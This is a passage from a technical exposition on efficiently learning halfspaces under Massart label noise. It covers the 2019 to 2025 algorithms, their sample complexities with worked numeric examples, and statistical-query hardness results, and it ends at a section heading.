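In the example the minimizer is wrong overall but right about A, the input furthest from its hyperplane. Diakonikolas and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. It sets λ = η + ε and repeats three steps on the inputs it has not yet settled:

1. Minimize the LeakyReLU loss by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts w slightly after each example, and scale the result to length 1.
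2. Find the threshold T for which w makes the smallest fraction of mistakes on the inputs with |w·x| ≥ T, considering only thresholds that keep a share of at least γε of the remaining inputs.
3. Store w and T as a rule, and set aside every input with |w·x| ≥ T.

The algorithm stops when less than an ε fraction of the inputs remains. To classify a new input, it finds the first rule in the list whose threshold the input reaches and outputs the sign of w·x. Inputs that reach no threshold get an arbitrary label.

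For the two-input example, take λ = 0.41. The first minimizer is about (0.62, 0.79), which puts A at distance 0.85 on the correct side and B at distance 0.33 on the wrong side. A threshold of 0.33 or less would keep both inputs, with an error of 0.45. Any threshold between 0.33 and 0.85 keeps only A, with an error of 0, so the algorithm picks one of these, say 0.8. This leaves only B, which has a flip rate of 0.4. Because this is just below λ, B's expected loss is slightly negative when w classifies it correctly, so the second minimizer points straight at B, at about (0.20, −0.98), and gives it the correct label. The error of the two rules together is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, which is OPT.

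The second rule on its own would mislabel A. The output is a list of halfspaces, each used to label points in its own region, so the algorithm is not a proper learner. A later algorithm by Chen and colleagues has the same error guarantee and returns a single halfspace.

Blum, Frieze and colleagues had also minimized a surrogate loss repeatedly, each time classifying the inputs far from the hyperplane and continuing with those near it. But they needed to repeat this only to keep the algorithm fast when the margin was tiny, and they fixed the threshold in advance. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that under Massart noise, this older algorithm does not reach even an error slightly below one half. Their own algorithm must search for a new threshold in every round.

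### Why a good region always exists

The proof needs two facts about each round: some vector has a clearly negative loss, and any vector with a negative loss is accurate on a region of reasonable size.

The first follows from the noise bound. At every input, the target function's loss is (η(x) − λ)·|w·x|, where w is now the target vector. Since η(x) is at most η, the factor η(x) − λ is at most −ε. Since |w·x| is at least γ, the loss is at most −γε at every input, and so on average. A sharper bound on the average is −γ(λ − OPT). In the example this is −0.1 × (0.41 − 0.30) = −0.011, which is exactly the target's loss.

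The proof uses Massart's condition only here. The condition bounds the noise at each input, so it still holds when the algorithm removes part of the input space, as Moitra stresses. A bound on adversarial noise would not, because an adversary who can corrupt 1% of all labels could put every wrong label in the last few percent of inputs to remain. After a few rounds, the target function might then be wrong about much of what is left.

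The other fact is the threshold lemma. Suppose L(w) < 0 and all inputs have length at most 1. The lemma guarantees a threshold T for which

- the region |w·x| ≥ T has probability at least |L(w)|/(2λ), and
- the error of w within that region is at most λ − |L(w)|/2.

The proof rests on a different way of reading the loss. Draw T at random between 0 and 1. An input at distance |w·x| lands in the region with probability |w·x|, which is exactly its weight in the loss. So L(w) is the average, over all thresholds T, of

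G(T) = E[(err(w, x) − λ) · 1{|w·x| ≥ T}].

G(T) is negative exactly when the error within the region is below λ. In the first round of the example, G(T) is +0.040 for thresholds up to 0.33, where the region holds both inputs. It is −0.1025 for thresholds from 0.33 to 0.85, where the region holds only A, and 0 beyond that. The average is 0.332 × 0.040 − 0.517 × 0.1025 = −0.040, which equals the loss of the minimizer. If the average is negative, G(T) must be negative at some threshold, so w has error below λ in that threshold's region.

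Let ζ = |L(w)|/2, and let F(T) be G(T) plus ζ times the probability of the region. The added term is at most ζ on average over T, because no distance exceeds 1. The average of F(T) is therefore at most −2ζ + ζ = −ζ, so F(T) ≤ 0 for some T. Dividing F(T) by the probability of the region shows that the error there is at most λ − ζ, which is the lemma's claim about accuracy.

For the claim about size, let T₀ be the smallest threshold with F(T) ≤ 0. F is positive below T₀, so the thresholds from T₀ to 1 account for all of its negative average, and the integral of F over them is at most −ζ. F(T) is at least −λ times the probability of its region, and the region shrinks as T increases, so this integral is also at least −λ times the probability of the region at T₀. That probability is therefore at least ζ/λ = |L(w)|/(2λ), which completes the proof.

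The lemma's bounds are conservative. In the first round of the example, the lemma guarantees an error of at most 0.39 on a region with at least 4.8% of the inputs, but the algorithm finds a region with 25% of the inputs and an error of 0.

### From one region to the whole input space

Gradient descent only needs to find an approximate minimizer. If its loss is within γε/2 of the minimum, then L(w) ≤ −γε/2, and the lemma gives a region that contains at least about γε/2 of the remaining inputs and has error below η + ε. After k rounds, the share of unsettled inputs is at most (1 − γε/2)^k. This falls below ε after about (2/(γε)) · ln(1/ε) rounds, or about 9,200 for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, so the final list can contain thousands of halfspaces. Each settled region has an error of at most about η + ε, and the arbitrary labels on the leftover inputs add at most about ε more. Running the algorithm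 with a somewhat smaller ε brings the total to η + ε.

The learner needs a polynomial but very large number of examples. In each round, it must measure the error to within ε on a region that may contain only a fraction γε of the inputs, so it must estimate probabilities to within about γε². This takes around 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples, and with about 1/(γε) rounds the total is of order 1/(γ³ε⁵), up to logarithms. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10^13. The dimension affects the running time but not this count. In *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025) estimate that a learner with unlimited computing time needs about 1/(hγ²ε) examples, which for these values is 10,000 divided by the gap h. Their efficient algorithm needs about 1/(γ²ε²), or one million.

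With a margin, the first round finds a vector with a more negative loss if OPT is at least ξ below η, and the final error is then below η by an amount of order γ²ξ². For γ = 0.1 and ξ = 0.1, the proof yields an improvement of about six in a million, so in practice the guarantee is η.

### Inputs without a margin

In most data, some inputs lie very close to the target hyperplane. If the coordinates are b-bit integers, the margin can be exponentially small in the dimension, which makes the bounds above useless. But the algorithm needs the margin only to ensure that the target function has a clearly negative loss, and for that it is enough that the inputs are a reasonable distance from the target hyperplane on average.

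Outliers can make even the average tiny. Suppose that out of every thousand inputs, 999 have length about 1 and one has length 1,000,000. After scaling all lengths to at most 1, the ordinary inputs lie within about a millionth of every hyperplane through the origin, and the loss depends almost entirely on the outlier. Blum, Frieze and colleagues encountered this problem under RCN and introduced a procedure for removing outliers, which Dunagan and Vempala later improved. An input x is a β-outlier if, in some direction w, (w·x)² is at least β times its average over all the inputs. The procedure uses about d²b unlabeled inputs to compute an ellipsoid that contains at least half of the distribution and no β-outliers, where β is of order d·b up to logarithms.

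In every round, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues applies this procedure to the unsettled inputs and works only inside the ellipsoid. It stretches the space so that the average of (w·x)² is the same in all directions, then shrinks it until no input is longer than 1. Halfspaces remain halfspaces under this map, and the labels do not change. The average of (w·x)² is now at least Γ in every direction, where Γ is about 1/(db). Distances from the target hyperplane are now at most 1, so each is at least as large as its square, and their average is also at least Γ. The target function's loss is then at most −εΓ, with Γ replacing γ. The threshold lemma still holds, because its proof doesn't use a margin. The algorithm leaves inputs outside the ellipsoid for a later round.

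The sample size becomes d³b³/ε⁵ up to logarithms. For 100 features of 16 bits and ε = 0.01, that is about 4 × 10^19 examples, far beyond any data set. The theorem established that the data and computation needed grow polynomially, which nobody had shown for any error below one half. Even with correct labels, removing the dependence on b would require a linear programming method whose number of steps does not depend on the size of the numbers.

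### What convex surrogates cannot do

The NeurIPS (2019) meta-review of the paper called the η + ε error guarantee a breakthrough, but added that resolving the problem would mean getting within ε of the optimal error. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved two theorems that count against reaching that error with a better surrogate than LeakyReLU, and against the more modest goal of doing without the long list of regions.

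The first concerns learners that minimize one convex surrogate over the whole input space and use the resulting halfspace everywhere. Suppose the learner minimizes the average of φ(y·(w·x)) over vectors w of length at most 1, where φ is any decreasing convex function. For every small enough margin γ, there is a distribution on the plane with Massart noise bounded by η on which the learner's halfspace misclassifies at least a min(η/(8γ), 1/2) share of the inputs. For a noise bound of 1% and a margin of 0.01, this is 12.5%. If the margin is 0.0025, it is one half, which is no better than random guessing.

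The construction depends on how φ treats correct answers. If φ gives them little credit compared with the penalty for a mistake, flipped labels at a common input move the minimizer away from a good classifier. If φ gives them more, as LeakyReLU does with λ = η, the proof needs no wrong labels. Suppose the learner allows for 1% noise and sets λ = 0.01, but every label is correct. Input F = (0.5, −0.5) has probability 0.4 and label +1, and input N = (0.001, −0.002) has probability 0.6 and label −1. The vector (0.83, 0.55) classifies both correctly. But F is far from the origin and N is near it, so the loss depends mostly on the credit for F. The minimizer is about (0.87, −0.50), which puts F on the correct side of the decision boundary at distance 0.68 and N on the wrong side at distance 0.002, for an error of 60%, worse than random guessing.

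The 2019 algorithm succeeds on this example because it keeps the prediction for F, removes F, and then learns N correctly from what remains. The theorem therefore rules out minimizing a single fixed surrogate, but not methods that repeatedly minimize a surrogate on changing parts of the data.

The other theorem covers the same scheme with any decreasing convex function in place of LeakyReLU. For each such function, there is a distribution on which the minimizer's error is at least a constant fraction of η, whatever threshold the learner picks. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe this limit as nearly η in their introduction, but their formal proof gives about η/4 when the margin is small. For LeakyReLU, another pair of correctly labeled inputs shows that the limit is close to η.

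Let P = (0.5, −0.4) have probability 0.7 and label +1, and let Q = (0.5, −0.6) have probability 0.3 and label −1. The vector (0.71, 0.71) separates them with a margin of 0.07, so OPT is 0. Suppose the learner is given only an upper bound of 0.4 on the flip rates and again uses λ = 0.41. The minimizer is about (0.99, −0.15), which labels both inputs +1, with P at distance 0.56 from the hyperplane and Q at 0.59. The misclassified input, Q, is now further from the hyperplane, so a higher threshold would keep Q and drop P. The algorithm does best to keep both, which classifies all the inputs in one round with an error of 0.30. If P and Q are closer together, the same thing can happen even when Q has a probability of almost 0.41.

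A smaller λ would have helped here, since no label is wrong. But the proof that the target function has a negative loss requires λ to exceed every flip rate, including those of rare inputs. A few very noisy inputs can therefore force a λ that is far too high for all the others. Diakonikolas and colleagues thought it plausible that no efficient algorithm can improve on η, and later hardness proofs have largely confirmed this.

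## Later algorithms: one linear rule, fewer examples, other classifiers

The 2019 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues had two practical problems besides its error of η + ε. It returns a list that can contain thousands of halfspaces, although a single halfspace determines the correct labels. It also needs about 1/(γ³ε⁵) examples, or 10^13 for γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. Chen and colleagues replaced the list with one halfspace in 2020. In January 2025, two groups working independently cut the number of examples to about 1/(γ²ε²), or one million for the same γ and ε.

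### Learning as a game

Chen and colleagues describe learning as a game. One player, the learner, picks a vector w of length at most 1. An opponent looks at w and gives every input a weight c(x) ≥ 0, with the weights averaging 1. The score is the weighted LeakyReLU loss of w,

E[c(x) · (err(w, x) − λ) · |w·x|],

with λ slightly above η. The learner wants a low score and the opponent a high one.

The target vector gets a negative score whatever weights the opponent chooses, because its loss is negative at every input. If w disagrees with the target function on some inputs, the opponent can put all the weight there. The error of w on those inputs is 1 − η(x), which is above λ, so the score is positive unless the inputs lie exactly on w's hyperplane. A learner who could keep the score negative against any choice of weights would therefore reach OPT. The learner's problem is convex, because the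 loss is convex in w for any fixed weights and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

The opponent's best move is hard to compute. The opponent may choose any reweighting, including one that concentrates on a set so rare that the sample contains no example from it. Finding the inputs that w gets wrong is also the problem the learner is trying to solve.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the opponent to slabs that contain at least a fraction ε of the inputs. A slab is the set of inputs within some distance r of w's hyperplane. The opponent then chooses only r, and the learner can find the best r by sorting the sample by distance from the hyperplane.

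In the two-input example from the previous section, with λ = 0.41, the first minimizer (0.62, 0.79) mislabels B but still has a negative average loss, because A is far from the boundary and its negative loss outweighs the positive loss at B. A slab with r between B's distance of 0.33 and A's distance of 0.85 contains only B, so the average loss there is (0.6 − 0.41) × 0.33 = +0.063, and A no longer offsets the mistake.

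### Why slabs are enough

Chen and colleagues proved that the weaker opponent can still detect every halfspace w with error at least λ + 2ε, because some slab with probability at least 2ε has a loss of zero or more.

To see why, suppose every slab of that size has a negative loss. As in the threshold lemma, the loss on a slab is an average over its outer rings, where a ring contains the inputs at distances between s and r. If that average is negative, some outer ring has error below λ. Removing that ring leaves a smaller slab, and the argument repeats until the remaining slab has probability below 2ε. Everything outside it has error below λ, so the total error is below λ + 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.

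The learner then takes a gradient step on the slab where w does worst. On that slab, w has a loss of at least zero (up to sampling error) and the target vector has a loss of at most about −γε. Because the loss on a fixed slab is convex, the step must move w towards the target vector. In the example, the steps move w towards B. With exact averages and Chen and colleagues' step sizes, w reaches about (0.75, 0.13) after 17 steps. This one halfspace labels both inputs correctly, whereas the 2019 algorithm needed two halfspaces.

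The slab depends on w, so the objective is not convex, and gradient descent could get stuck. The proof avoids this problem by tracking the distance from w to the target vector, which cannot shrink forever. After at most 145/(γ²ε²) steps, some w must have had an error of at most η + ε, and the algorithm, FilterTron, finds it with a separate test sample. The 2019 theorem against fixed convex surrogates does not apply because FilterTron picks the weights after seeing w.

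FilterTron uses fresh examples at every step and needs about 1/(γ⁴ε⁵) in total, more than the 2019 algorithm needs when γ is small. Chen and colleagues instead use a cutting-plane method, which tracks a region that must contain a good vector and uses each gradient to remove part of that region. This method takes far fewer rounds and needs about 1/(γ⁴ε³) examples in total.

A variant with multiplicative updates suits rules that depend on few features. To learn a rule that requires k particular features out of d to be present, it needs about k⁴ · log(d)/ε⁵ examples, so adding thousands of irrelevant features increases that number only modestly.

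### Turning any accurate classifier into one halfspace

Chen and colleagues showed how to convert an accurate classifier h that is not linear, such as a neural network or a list of halfspaces, into a single halfspace with almost the same error. The procedure needs only h's predictions.

Suppose h has error 4% and the current halfspace w has error 10%. Since their errors differ, they must disagree on some inputs, say 8% of them. Exactly one of them matches the observed label on each example there, so their errors in this region add up to 8 points. The 6-point gap also comes entirely from this region, so w accounts for 7 of the 8 points and gets 7 out of 8 labels wrong there. In general, the worse classifier is wrong more than half the time where the two disagree.

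The procedure plays the slab game only on the region where w and h disagree. The error of w there exceeds 1/2, and hence λ, so the opponent can always find a slab where w has a positive loss. The target vector has a negative loss on that slab, because Massart's condition holds on every part of the input space. Each step therefore moves w closer to the target vector, until w's error is within ε of h's. With a noise bound of 0.49, the ordinary game can only improve halfspaces whose error is above 49%. Given an h with 1% error, this procedure can improve any halfspace whose error is noticeably above 1%. It needs about 1/ε times as many examples, because they have to come from the region of disagreement.

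This relies on the Massart assumption, under which the halfspace f has the lowest error of any classifier, so some halfspace always does at least as well as h. Under adversarial noise, h might fit patterns that no halfspace can, and results in complexity theory suggest that no general conversion exists.

### An adversary who sees the whole sample

The algorithms of Chen and colleagues also withstand the adaptive adversary introduced earlier, which sees the whole sample and the coin tosses that decide which labels it controls before it sets those labels. The proofs still hold because they use the noise model only to show that the target vector w has a negative loss. An input x adds (1 − λ)·|w·x| to that loss if its label is flipped and −λ·|w·x| otherwise, so the loss is largest when the adversary flips every label it controls. In that case the loss is an average over independent coins, each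 of which gives the adversary control with probability η < λ, so on a large enough sample it is negative with high probability. Chen and colleagues state this robustness for all their algorithms and for the 2019 one, and write out the proof for halfspaces without a margin. In this setting they measure error on the corrupted data set itself, which the learner can split at random into training and test parts.

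### Fewer examples: the 2025 algorithms

Diakonikolas and Zarifis explain that the slab game, like the 2019 algorithm, must estimate a quantity to within ε on a region that may contain only an ε fraction of the inputs. This estimate alone takes about 1/ε³ examples.

The 2025 algorithms avoid this problem by using all the inputs but cancelling the weight |w·x| in the LeakyReLU loss, because that weight means inputs close to the hyperplane have almost no effect on the loss. Removing the weight would make the loss non-convex, so the algorithms instead divide by each input's distance from the current hyperplane and hold that divisor fixed for one step. The loss for that step is convex, and at the current vector it equals the error minus λ. The target vector's loss is still at most zero, because dividing by a positive number does not change a sign.

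The divisor can be almost zero for inputs very near the current hyperplane, which would make the steps wildly noisy. The Perspectron, which Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, adds γ to it. It sets λ = η, starts from w = 0, draws one example (x, y) at a time and updates

w ← w − s · ((1 − 2η) · sign(w·x) − y) · x/(|w·x| + γ),

where s is a small step size. If w predicts the wrong label, the bracket is −2(1 − η)y, and if it predicts the right one, the bracket is −2ηy. Every example therefore pushes w towards its observed label, but the push is stronger after a mistake. When η = 0, only mistakes count, as in the Perceptron.

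Diakonikolas and Zarifis use the same update with max(|w·x|, γ/2) as the divisor, and rescale w to length 1 whenever its length exceeds 1. Both algorithms finish by testing all the vectors they produced on fresh examples and keeping the best.

In the two-input example with η = 0.4, the average push without the divisor is proportional to (0.05, 0.05). This moves w towards (0.71, 0.71), which mislabels B. With the divisor and γ = 0.1, the average push at (0.62, 0.79) is proportional to (0.09, −0.14), because the divisor gives more weight to B, which is close to the hyperplane. This turns w towards a correct answer. Once w labels B correctly, the pushes from B cancel on average, and those from A can turn w back. The vectors may therefore stay near the boundary between correct and incorrect answers, which is why the algorithm needs the final test.

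The number of examples needed comes from tracking the squared distance between w and the target vector. While the error of w is above η + ε, each step reduces this distance by at least 4sε on average, before counting random fluctuations, which add back at most 4s²/γ². With s = γ²ε/2, the net reduction is at least γ²ε² per step. The squared distance starts at 1 and cannot fall below 0, so after about 1/(γ²ε²) steps some vector must have had an error below η + ε. The argument needs the margin because a misclassified input then lies at least γ from the target hyperplane, which offsets the γ added to the divisor.

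The table gives the number of examples up to constants and logarithms. The last column takes γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

| Learner | Noise | Output | Error | Examples | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, one surrogate | RCN | One halfspace | η + ε = OPT + ε | 1/(γ⁴ε²) | 10^8 |
| 2019, list of regions | Massart | Many halfspaces | η + ε | 1/(γ³ε⁵) | 10^13 |
| Chen and colleagues, gradient steps | Massart | One halfspace | η + ε | 1/(γ⁴ε⁵) | 10^14 |
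| Chen and colleagues, cutting planes | Massart | One halfspace | η + ε | 1/(γ⁴ε³) | 10^10 |
| Both 2025 algorithms | Massart | One halfspace | η + ε | 1/(γ²ε²) | 10^6 |
| Best efficient methods for RCN (2023) | RCN | One halfspace | η + ε = OPT + ε | 1/(γ²ε²) | 10^6 |
| Unlimited computing time | Massart | One halfspace | OPT + ε | 1/(hγ²ε) | 10^4/h |

Constants increase the number of examples considerably. For a 5% chance of failure, the Perspectron's theorem requires about 98 million examples in this case. Someone could still collect a data set of that size, unlike one with 10^13 examples.

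The dependence on ε probably can't be improved much, because even under RCN, statistical query algorithms need a number of examples that grows as 1/ε². The best dependence on the margin γ is less clear. Diakonikolas and Zarifis cite a lower bound of order 1/(γε²) for such algorithms, while Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a weaker one of order 1/(√γ · ε²).

### In what sense Massart noise is no harder than random noise

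In a paper subtitled "Massart is No Harder than Random", Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm can reach an error of η + ε with the same number of examples, up to logarithmic factors, whether every flip rate equals η or an adversary lowers some of them.

But η + ε is the best possible error plus ε only under RCN, since under Massart noise OPT can be well below η. With η = 0.2 and an error of 0.21, the clean error under RCN is 0.01/0.6, or 1.7%. In the earlier Massart example, which has the same noise bound but an OPT of 0.038, the clean error could be about 22%, because the algorithms have not been proven to benefit from the cleaner labels. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) gives strong evidence that this limit applies to all efficient algorithms.

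### Halfspaces without a margin

In 2020, Chen and colleagues had already divided by |w·x| for inputs with no margin. They combined this with outlier removal and the ellipsoid method, a cutting-plane technique, to learn a single halfspace from a number of examples that grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε⁵. The update is close to one that Cohen used for RCN in 1997. Cohen's version included an extra factor that differed between correctly and incorrectly classified examples, which made it hard to analyze under Massart noise. Chen and colleagues showed that removing this factor solves the problem.

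Their sample size still grows with b, the number of bits per coordinate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that a 2021 algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Tzamos needs a number of examples polynomial in d and 1/ε, regardless of margin or bit length, but that the polynomial is large. They regard about d/ε² examples as the natural next goal. Diakonikolas and Zarifis expect that their own method would achieve the 1/ε² dependence in this setting, but with too high a power of d.

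### When noise depends on the distance from the boundary

In a generalized linear model, such as logistic regression, the probability of each label depends only on w·x, where w is the target vector. The average label at x is σ(w·x) for some increasing function σ with σ(−t) = −σ(t), so the flip rate is (1 − |σ(w·x)|)/2, which is highest near the hyperplane w·x = 0.

The Massart version treats this flip rate as an upper limit and lets an adversary choose any lower rate at each input. Algorithms can then guarantee an error close to the average of the limits, which may be much lower than the largest. Suppose the limit is 0.4 for the tenth of inputs nearest the boundary and 0.05 for the rest. A halfspace algorithm given only the noise bound guarantees an error of 0.4 + ε. The guarantee for the generalized linear model is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.085, plus ε. This partly solves the problem of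 a few very noisy inputs weakening the guarantee for all the others, provided the noisy inputs are near the boundary.

Chen and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for this setting. It doesn't need to know σ, but σ must not change too abruptly. It also tolerates an adversary who raises flip rates above the limit by up to ζ, though this adds ζ to the error.

The 2019 approach fails here because the achievable error varies between regions. In the example, it might settle the clean nine tenths with an error of 0.085, when 0.05 was possible. With an error of 0.4 on the rest, the total would be 0.117. The new algorithm therefore settles a region only after checking that it cannot do much better there, and otherwise splits the region or merges it with others. The output is again a complicated classifier, unless ζ = 0, in which case a single halfspace suffices.

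Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume a known σ, a margin and ζ = 0. Their modified Perspectron replaces (1 − 2η) · sign(w·x) with σ(w·x) and adds about γε/2, rather than γ, to the divisor. It needs about 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples, or 10^10 in the running example. It is an open question whether the extra factor of 1/ε² is necessary.

### Boosting other kinds of classifier

Boosting turns a weak learner, whose error is only slightly below one half, into a strong one by running it repeatedly on reweighted data and combining the resulting classifiers by voting. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gave the first efficient booster for this noise model. It works for any class of classifiers that has a weak learner, not just halfspaces.

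Ordinary boosting reduces the weight of examples that the vote classifies correctly, and this can violate the Massart condition. Suppose the flip rate at x is 0.2 and the vote predicts the correct label. If the booster cuts the weight of correctly labeled copies of x to a tenth and leaves the flipped copies alone, the correct copies have weight 0.08 and the flipped ones 0.2. The weak learner's examples at x are then mislabeled 71% of the time.

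The new booster instead withholds x from the weak learner, whatever its label, once the vote on x is confident. It regularly checks the error of the vote on the withheld inputs. If that error exceeds η + ε, it brings those inputs back with weights that keep the noise below one half. The final error is about η(1 + O(α)), where the weak learner must work for noise bounds up to 1/2 − α. If the weak learner beats chance by a margin of κ, the booster calls it about log²(1/η)/κ² times.

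Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that, if one-way functions exist (a standard assumption in cryptography), no efficient booster that treats the weak learner as a black box can do essentially better, even when OPT is far below η. As an application, they gave the first efficient learner for unions of k rectangles under Massart noise, with error η + ε. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension when k is fixed, but grows very quickly with k.

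### Examples that arrive one at a time

In online learning, an adversary chooses the inputs, so they need not follow a fixed distribution. In each of T rounds, the learner predicts the label of the adversary's input and then sees the observed label, which is flipped with a probability below η. The learner aims to make few mistakes in total. Without a margin, the adversary can make the learner err in every round even if all labels are correct.

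A 2009 method makes nearly as few mistakes as the target function, but its running time is exponential in the dimension. Before 2024, no efficient algorithm was known to beat random guessing, which makes T/2 mistakes on T examples. *Online Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2024) gave one that makes at most ηT + O(T^(3/4)/γ). It divides the LeakyReLU loss by the input's distance from the current hyperplane, as the 2025 algorithms later did. Without this division, the adversary could choose inputs so close to the hyperplane that the learner would get almost no signal from them.

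The extra term shrinks slowly as a share of the rounds. With γ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, it is still 10% after 100 million rounds. For η = 0.2, that means about 30 million mistakes, compared with 50 million for guessing.

The same work extends the method to choosing among k options, such as which of several articles to show a reader, when the learner sees the reward only for the option it picks. It assumes that a hidden linear score ranks the options and that each option's expected reward is at least Δ higher than that of any lower-scoring option. Over T rounds, the algorithm collects about (1 − 1/k)ΔT more reward than random choice. With two options, this reduces to the online classification result.

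## Proofs of hardness: why efficient algorithms stop at the noise bound

In the earlier example, the noise bound is 0.2 and OPT is 0.038. With enough data and unlimited computing time, ERM would find a classifier with error close to 0.038. The efficient algorithms that work for every input distribution guarantee only an error of 0.2. Between 2020 and 2022, four proofs gave strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can close this gap in general. The proofs apply even to learners that may output any efficiently computable classifier, not just a halfspace.

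### What a statistical query algorithm can see

Three of the four proofs concern statistical query algorithms, which receive averages over the whole distribution instead of individual examples. The algorithm chooses a function of the input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and gets the function's average. This answer may be off by any amount up to a tolerance τ. For instance, the algorithm might request the average of the label times the input's third coordinate.

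About 1/τ² examples are enough to answer a query to within τ. An SQ algorithm that makes polynomially many queries, with a tolerance no finer than one over a polynomial, is therefore the counterpart of an ordinary efficient algorithm. An SQ lower bound proves that every SQ algorithm for a task needs either more than polynomially many queries or a finer tolerance. The proof requires no unproven conjecture, because it relies only on how little the query answers reveal.

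The bound applies only to statistical query algorithms. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, list spectral methods, moment methods and local search among the techniques that fit the statistical query model. The known exception in this part of learning theory is Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of linear equations exactly and has no counterpart that uses only approximate averages. Every known algorithm for halfspaces under Massart noise fits the model.

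### The first bound, from a model of evolution

Chen and colleagues proved the first lower bound in 2020, using correlational queries, which ask for the average of y · G(x) for some function G. Under Massart noise, this equals the average of (1 − 2η(x)) · f(x) · G(x), where 1 − 2η(x) is the input weight described earlier. An algorithm that uses only correlational queries therefore cannot distinguish Massart noise from clean data with a distorted input distribution, except by a constant factor in the answers.

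Researchers had already studied algorithms of this kind in a model of evolution as learning, which Valiant proposed in 2009. In this model, random mutations of a classifier survive if they perform well. Feldman showed that evolution in this model can learn exactly what algorithms using correlational queries can learn, and later proved that such algorithms cannot efficiently learn conjunctions, which are rules that output +1 when k particular features are all present. His proof uses a family of input distributions that are all very close to the uniform distribution, in which every feature is an independent fair coin toss.

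Chen and colleagues extended this bound to Massart noise. An adversary can choose flip rates that imitate any of Feldman's distorted distributions while the real inputs stay uniform. General queries don't help the learner, because each one splits into a correlational part and a part that depends only on the inputs, which the learner can compute itself if it knows the input distribution. An efficient SQ algorithm that reached OPT on uniform inputs under Massart noise would therefore give an efficient correlational algorithm for Feldman's problem.

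Under this bound, an SQ learner with d features needs at least (d/8k)^(k/9) queries, or a tolerance finer than one over that number, to get within 2^(−k)/12 of OPT. If k grows like log d, this gap from OPT shrinks only polynomially in d, but the number of queries grows faster than any polynomial. The growth is slow at first, and for a million features and k = 20 the formula gives about 270 million queries.

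This result excludes only errors extremely close to OPT. Under uniform inputs, a conjunction of k features outputs +1 on a 2^(−k) fraction of inputs, and all the difficulty lies in that fraction. OPT is also about half the noise bound in the construction, so an algorithm with error 1.1 · OPT, or 2 · OPT, remained possible.

### Hiding the answer in a comb

Diakonikolas and Kane proved that no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times η, even when OPT is far smaller. In their data set, the label is +1 with probability 1 − η and −1 otherwise, so a classifier that always answers +1 has error η, and the proof shows that doing much better is hard.

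The inputs have m coordinates and look like samples from a standard Gaussian in every direction except one, which the learner doesn't know. Along this hidden direction, the positive examples lie in a set of narrow, separated intervals, and nearly all the negative examples lie in other such intervals. Someone who knew the direction could predict the labels almost perfectly.

A comb can still approximate a bell curve very closely. If the teeth are half a standard deviation apart, and each tooth's weight is proportional to the curve's height there, their total weight and variance differ from those of the full curve by less than 10^(−30). Higher moments, the averages of x³, x⁴ and so on, also match closely. Diakonikolas and Kane show that a query can then detect the comb only if it is aimed nearly along the hidden direction. In m dimensions, exponentially many directions are almost perpendicular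 to each other, and each query tests very few of them.

A halfspace in the original coordinates could not produce such data, because it outputs +1 about equally often on positive and negative examples when both groups match the moments of a Gaussian. Under Massart noise, the target must output +1 more often on the positive examples. The proof therefore uses a polynomial as the target and turns it into a halfspace by adding features. For example, the rule "−1 if a² + b² < 1" has a circular boundary in the coordinates a and b, but it is a halfspace in the five features a, b, a², ab and b². Similarly, (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) is negative only between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, so a degree-4 polynomial can pick out two teeth. More teeth require a higher degree and therefore more features.

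A polynomial can pick out only finitely many teeth, but a Gaussian has infinitely long tails. The target must therefore give one fixed answer far from the centre, and Massart's condition requires that answer to be the more common label at every input there. Diakonikolas and Kane made the teeth wider with distance from the centre, so that the positive teeth eventually merge and cover everything. Where positive and negative teeth overlap, their construction controls the ratio of the two groups only up to a constant factor, which weakens the final bound.

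### Reaching the noise bound exactly

In *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Nasser and Tiegel removed the constant with a simpler comb. The positive examples lie on equally spaced teeth of equal width. The negative examples lie on the same teeth shifted slightly sideways up to a certain distance from the centre, and on the unshifted teeth beyond it. The target outputs −1 on the shifted teeth and +1 elsewhere.

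Suppose η is 0.2, the teeth are 0.5 apart and the shift stops at four standard deviations. Within that distance of the centre, no positive example shares a tooth with a negative one, and every label is correct. Farther out, 80% of the labels at every tooth are +1 and the target outputs +1, so the flip rate is exactly 0.2. Only about 0.0063% of a bell curve lies that far out, so OPT is at most about 0.2 × 0.000063 = 0.000013. Someone who knew the hidden direction could therefore achieve an error of at most about one label in 80,000, while always answering +1, which doesn't require knowing the direction, gives an error of 0.2.

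The comb needs 17 shifted teeth, so the polynomial has degree 34. With 34 original coordinates, that gives about 3 × 10^19 features. The actual proof lets the spacing and the number of coordinates vary with the number of features N, and makes the teeth extremely narrow so that the small shift doesn't show up in the moments.

Under the resulting theorem, no efficient SQ algorithm can guarantee an error more than negligibly below η, for any noise bound η up to 1/2. This holds even if OPT is as small as 2^(−(log N)^c) for a constant c below 1, and even if every flip rate is either 0 or η. The algorithms of the previous sections can run on statistical queries and reach η + ε, so η is essentially the best error that efficient SQ algorithms can guarantee.

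Nasser and Tiegel also show why the earlier construction lost a constant factor. If the positive comb has only half the density of the negative one on some shared teeth, keeping the flip rate there at 0.2 requires raising the share of positive labels in the whole data set from 0.8 to 0.889. Always answering +1 then has an error of 0.111, so the proof can rule out only errors below that.

### Learning with Errors

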